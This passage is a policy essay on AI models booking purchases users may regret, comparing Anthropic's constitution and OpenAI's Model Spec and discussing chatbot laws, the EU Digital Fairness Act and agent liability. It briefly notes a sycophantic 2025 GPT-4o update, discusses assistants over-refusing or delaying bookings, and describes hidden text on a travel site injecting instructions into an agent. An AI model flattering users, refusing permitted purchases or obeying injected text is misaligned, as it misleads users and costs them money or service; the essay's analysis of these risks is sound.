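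The rule-makers weren't especially strict. They set caps well above the 9.6 boxes they thought, on average, a player should open. Because one box wipes out all winnings, players win the most on average by opening 12 or 13. A typical cap therefore stopped only players who were taking a bad gamble.

Rule-makers who knew that a player would have a day to think expected the player to choose about 11 boxes, compared with about 12 for a player who chose at once. Grossmann suggests that they saw the wait as a remedy for moderate mistakes and the cap as protection against extreme ones. This explanation is tentative, since the survey measured only their expectations about the average player.

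More knowledge has a different effect from more time. In an earlier experiment, *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024), Grossmann varied how much people knew about a choice, and others interfered less with those who knew more. If developers react similarly, a user who shows they understand the fare and refund terms may get more freedom than one who has only waited.

In the box experiment, rule-makers added restrictions but did not tighten the caps. They had unusually little reason to hold back, since they faced no penalty for using both tools and each had only a small chance of affecting a real player. By contrast, a company that annoys its users with both holds and refusals may lose them to a competitor. The box game also did not involve the anger or fear that usually leads legislators to impose waits.

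Outside the laboratory, a wait can also substitute for a ban that lawmakers aren't allowed to pass. Until 2022, the US Supreme Court barred states from placing an "undue burden" on access to abortion, and waiting periods generally passed that test. States can now ban abortion, and Grossmann notes that bans may replace the waits. Some legislators may have wanted a ban all along. It is therefore hard to infer the motive behind a soft measure from the measure alone.

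A developer that introduces overnight holds as a gentler alternative to refusals should first write down which refusals the holds will replace, so that it can later check whether they did. If the assistant refuses as many flight bookings six months later as it did before, and also delays hundreds of others, the developer has only added a restriction.

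## What developers' rules and new laws ask of assistants

Anthropic has published a constitution for Claude, and OpenAI has published its Model Spec. Both are long documents on how the companies' assistants should handle requests, including ones the user may regret, and each company uses its document in training. Legislators have made or proposed rules on chatbots that people talk to for hours, on addictive design and on manipulative websites. These documents and rules all affect what happens when someone asks at 1 a.m. for a 640-euro flight, though none of them was written with that case in mind.

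### Anthropic's constitution

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five things Claude should pay attention to when it helps someone. The right-hand column applies them to the flight.

| What Claude should consider | The flight at 1 a.m. |
|---|---|
| Immediate desires: what the person is asking for, read neither too literally nor too liberally | A ticket for this flight |
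| Final goals: the reason behind the request | Getting away after the quarrel |
| Background desiderata: standards the person hasn't mentioned | The right airport and a fair price |
| Autonomy: the person's right to decide about their own life | It is their money and their trip |
| Wellbeing: long-term flourishing as well as immediate interests | Their savings, and how they are coping tonight |

The first four mostly favour booking. The fifth gives Claude a reason to say something first, but probably not to refuse. In the constitution's example on autonomy, Claude disagrees with how a user wants a bug fixed. It can object, but should then try to fix the bug the user's way. With the flight, Claude would likewise mention the savings, offer a refundable fare and book whatever the user chooses. Askell and colleagues want Claude to treat people as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining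 what is good for them". They also say that an unhelpful answer is never automatically a safe one.

The passage on reliance addresses reflective preferences most directly. It is acceptable for people to rely on Claude in ways they "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so Claude can just write it, but the situation changes if they have said they want to improve. A user who lets Claude book all their trips would probably endorse that reliance, but one who turns only to Claude after every quarrel might not. In that case, Claude should support them while showing that it cares about them having other people to turn to.

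Anthropic wants people to return to Claude only as they would to a trusted friend, because it does them good. It also wants them to leave a conversation "feeling better off", though surveying people about this at the end of each chat could reward the flattery that Claude's constitution condemns.

Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules because rules fail in situations nobody foresaw. It makes exceptions, for instance when people would be more likely to try manipulating an assistant that had no firm commitment. A user trying to talk an assistant out of enforcing the user's own 300-euro limit is a mild example of such manipulation. This suggests that even a developer that shares Anthropic's view should treat such limits as rules.

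Operators, Anthropic's term for companies that build products on Claude, can also restrict what Claude talks about. Claude should usually comply if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason. An airline could deploy Claude to sell tickets and tell it to discuss only the airline's own flights. A user might then never hear about a rival's 300-euro seat on Thursday, although a general-purpose assistant running on the same model would have found it.

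### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Human agency here means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

OpenAI's updated Model Spec addresses the conflict between momentary and reflective preferences more explicitly than the constitution does. In the main passage, quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI rejects both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". GPT should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences, or a chance to think more carefully. This is close to what Rawls and Brandt meant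 by an informed preference. In OpenAI's example of an angry email that the user might regret sending, GPT can raise that possibility and help the user think about it, but it mustn't act as though the user had already made the decision it expects them to reach.

Under the Spec, GPT can use its estimate of the chance that a user will change their mind to decide whether to speak up, but not to overrule them. If it were 95 percent sure that the user would regret the flight, it should say so, but still book the flight if they still wanted it.

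OpenAI gave a more general reason for this restraint in March 2026. It wrote that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if its models obeyed or ignored instructions according to the company's view of what is good for society. The same worry applies, on a smaller scale, to a company's view of what is good for one user.

Under a new subsection, GPT should treat memories and earlier conversations as evidence of what people intend and prefer. Mowshowitz reports that GPT should adjust to a user's history without overgeneralising from it or overriding the details of a request. So if a user mentioned saving money last week, GPT has good reason to point out a cheaper fare, but it should still follow a clear instruction.

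The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is poorly suited to self-binding. It ranks instructions by authority, with OpenAI's own rules first, then those of the developer who built the app, then the user's. When two instructions come from the same level, the later one wins, so "Forget the rule, just book it" would cancel the 300-euro rule that the user set last month. Mowshowitz finds this chain of command essentially unchanged in the new version. GPT is also supposed to follow the spirit of its instructions, so it might infer that the user wrote the rule for nights like this one, but the user could hardly count on that.

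A developer can avoid the problem by having the user set the limit outside the conversation. If the user enters it in the app's settings, the app can pass it to the model as a developer instruction, which outranks anything the user types later. Enforcing the limit in the payment software would be safer still, because the user couldn't bypass it by persuading the model.

### Where the two texts differ

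Under both documents, the assistant would handle the flight in nearly the same way, mentioning the savings, suggesting an alternative and booking if the user insists. The documents differ more over someone who talks to an assistant for six hours a day and calmly says they like doing so. Anthropic tells Claude not to foster engagement that isn't in the person's genuine interest, so Claude would still have a reason to encourage them to see friends. The passage Mowshowitz quotes from the Spec relies on what the user would think after reflection, and this user has apparently reflected. GPT would therefore have less reason to bring up the subject, though it still might, because care is one of OpenAI's five values.

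The passages on wellbeing and reflection don't specify how many times an assistant should raise a concern, or whether it may suggest waiting until morning by default. They also don't specify whether the assistant should go by what the user would think after a night's sleep or after the trip. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email is arguably one of the obvious ones, because it can nearly always wait, and a flight whose price is rising would have been a better test.

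### Do models follow these rules?

Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as described. OpenAI says its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 clearly breached the Spec, which already prohibited sycophancy.

*SpecEval* (2025) looked for such gaps systematically. It split developers' published guidelines into separate statements, generated prompts to test each one, and used language models to judge whether the answers complied. Across 16 models from six developers, it found differences in compliance of up to 20 percent between developers. Each developer's own models judged its outputs, so the test set a fairly low bar, since a model only had to follow the guidelines as its developer's models interpreted them.

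A more relevant test, *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025), used language models to simulate users and to score assistants on six kinds of support for human agency, such as asking clarifying questions, leaving important decisions to the user and not manipulating the user's values. Support was low to moderate overall. Anthropic's models did best on average but worst at avoiding value manipulation, so an assistant can be good at leaving people to decide and still nudge them towards particular values. These tests used models from 2025, and today's may do better or worse. The users were also simulated, and a test of support for reflective preferences would need to ask real users later whether they regret their choices.

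### Break reminders and chatbot laws

Since August 2025, ChatGPT has shown users reminders that suggest taking a break during long sessions. Two American states now require periodic reminders from companion chatbots, which people talk to for company or emotional support. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they aren't communicating with a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to remind users they know are minors, every three hours, that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. Neither law is aimed at bots that only do customer service.

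Telling people they are talking to a machine may not change much. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants who got an approving answer felt equally in the right whether they believed it came from a person or an AI. Someone who has spent an evening hearing that a quarrel was entirely the other person's fault will probably still believe it after the notice.

Telling them to take a break is more promising, since it interrupts people who would otherwise carry on without thinking. But three hours is late. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, someone who has had enough still looks at another item with probability p after each one. If a reminder always stopped them after k unwanted items, the average number of unwanted items would be:

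p(1 − pᵏ) / (1 − p)

With a p of 0.7 and no reminder, people see about 2.3 unwanted items on average. A reminder after the first unwanted item lowers the average to 0.7, but a reminder after the tenth leaves it at almost 2.3 because few people get that far. Those who do would benefit, so a reminder that late might be reasonable in a law meant for the heaviest users. However, real reminders don't always work, and people learn to dismiss a message that appears at fixed times.

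The flight takes a minute to book, so a timed reminder would never appear, and the relevant safeguard is confirmation. OpenAI said when it launched its ChatGPT agent in July 2025 that it had trained the agent to ask permission before consequential actions such as purchases. Anthropic's browser extension for Claude launched with a similar check. These checks are better at catching the assistant's mistakes than the user's.

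### The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's proposal of 11 November 2026 would go further than the state laws by regulating the design of products as well as the notices they show. Its text may still change a lot, and if the European Parliament and the Council adopt it, it would apply twelve months after entering into force.

The Act would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission could then investigate some large infringements itself and fine companies up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that the Commission, in its impact assessment, estimates the measures could prevent 13.7 billion euros of harm a year, including the value of lost time. That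 is about 30 euros for each person in the EU.

Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, point out that "addictive design" has never before appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text. It now appears in two proposals, the Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September to protect children online. Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act covers addictive features, including some interactions with AI. Its main remedy is an off switch, which Kitson (2026), in *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off*, describes as a right for users to turn such features off.

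The Commission considered turning these features off by default but decided against it. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the proposal but objects that it leaves too much of the work to users. The evidence on phone limits supports her, since few people use the tools already on their phones.

The Commission's choice has some merit, though. Suppose a chatbot ends every reply with an inviting question. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, 300 would on reflection prefer not to get these questions, but only one user in ten ever changes a setting.

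| | Feature on, with an off switch | Feature off by default |
|---|---|---|
| Users who change the setting | 30 of the 300 | 70 of the 700 |
| Users left with a setting they wouldn't choose | 270 | 630 |

By this count, the off switch does better. The other default would be preferable only if being stuck with the questions were more than 2.3 times as bad as missing them (630 divided by 270). It could easily be that bad for a feature that keeps people up until 3 a.m. The company also has a strong incentive to help users turn the questions on and little incentive to help them turn the questions off. If half of the 700 switched them on after a prompt, only 350 would go without, and the threshold would fall to 1.3. The same prompts might also persuade some of the 300. Asking every new user to choose, with no default, would avoid most of these problems if the company asked neutrally and not late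 at night.

Two other articles could affect the flight. Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. Existing rules of this kind cover only online platforms, but this one would cover every trader with an online interface. A travel site that showed the user a false countdown might well break it.

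Article 13 would bar traders from using profiling to personalise prices in a way that is reasonably likely to cause harm if they know with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Under the proposal, a consumer can be vulnerable because of a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". A death in the family could meet this test, but an ordinary quarrel probably couldn't. The airline usually wouldn't know about either, but the assistant might. If it told the airline that the user was upset, needed to fly urgently and would pay, it would be helping the airline to raise the fare.

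*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposed act protects consumers well enough when AI agents act for them. This first assessment focuses on other parts of the text, such as manipulative design and enforcement.

### Who has agreed when an agent buys

EU consumer law assumes that a human decides to buy. Busch shows why this assumption matters when an AI agent places the order. Online shoppers press a labelled order button to acknowledge that they must pay. An agent may send its order directly to an airline's computer, without a screen or button, and it is unresolved whether the agent can acknowledge the obligation on the user's behalf.

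Suppose the user says "get me on a flight tonight" and the agent buys the 640-euro ticket without asking again. If the agent's acknowledgement counts as the user's, as it might if a human assistant had placed the order, the user has to pay. But if the law requires the user's own acknowledgement, they may not be bound, just as they aren't today when the order button is badly labelled. That would protect them where the ordinary withdrawal right doesn't, since that right excludes flights. Airlines would then have good reason to turn away agents unless a human confirmed each purchase.

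Busch would rather build the legal requirements into the technical protocols that agents and shops use to communicate. The order could include a record that the user saw the price and the refund terms and agreed to both at 1:04 a.m. It could also include the user's own rules, such as "nothing over 300 euros before 7 a.m.", and the airline's system could then offer to hold the fare instead of selling the ticket.

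Disclosure rules have a similar problem. They limit and simplify what sellers must tell people because human attention is limited, but an agent can read forty pages of conditions in a moment. This helps the user only if the agent passes on the one condition that matters, such as that a ticket is non-refundable.

For ordinary goods, the case for a withdrawal right is at least as strong when an agent places the order. A user whose agent buys a suitcase hasn't seen it, and may not even have seen a picture. The natural reading of the law is that they can return it like any other online purchase, though Busch wants legislators to clarify how consumer law applies to such transactions. A shop that tells only the agent about the right may not have legally informed the user, who could then have another twelve months to withdraw. A shop selling a downloadable guidebook would also be taking a risk if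 it let the agent waive the right for the user.

### Who pays for a mistaken order

An agent can also buy the wrong thing. Busch finds that existing rules give little guidance on how to divide the loss among the consumer, the agent's provider and the seller. The answer depends on consumer law, contract law, product liability and the EU's AI Act. One sensible starting point is to ask who could most easily have prevented the mistake.

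| What happened | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The user asked for tonight's flight and the agent booked Thursday's | The agent's provider |
| Hidden text on a travel site tricked the agent into adding insurance | The site's owner, then the provider |
| The airline's system sent the agent the wrong baggage rules | The airline |
| The agent booked exactly what the user asked for, and the user regrets it | The user |

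The second case is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions for an AI system in material it will read. EU law protects consumers from manipulative design, but Busch notes that it gives no equivalent protection to the agents acting for them. Article 10 of the proposed Act might help. The hidden text deceives only the agent, but the user ends up buying insurance they didn't want, which arguably distorts a consumer's economic behaviour.

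Who pays for mistakes also affects how often assistants ask for confirmation. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in one of every 200 flight bookings, at an average loss of 400 euros. Mistakes then cost 2 euros per booking. A confirmation screen that caught three-quarters of them would save 1.50 euros per booking, but might cost the provider 50 cents per booking in lost business from impatient customers. A provider that had to pay for mistakes would add the screen. If users paid instead, the provider would lose 50 cents per booking by adding it and might leave it out, unless users noticed the errors and went elsewhere.

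Busch wants rules to be stricter the more independently an agent acts, so an agent that asks the user at every step would face lighter duties than one that buys on its own. He also thinks legislators now risk more by waiting than by acting early, because they regulated online platforms only after a few companies had become hard to dislodge.

Whatever rule they choose for mistakes should probably not cover regret. If providers had to refund every purchase that a user regretted, people could book whatever they liked at 1 a.m. and make the provider pay for it the next morning. Providers would protect themselves by delaying or refusing orders from anyone who sounded upset, including the user whose father is in hospital.
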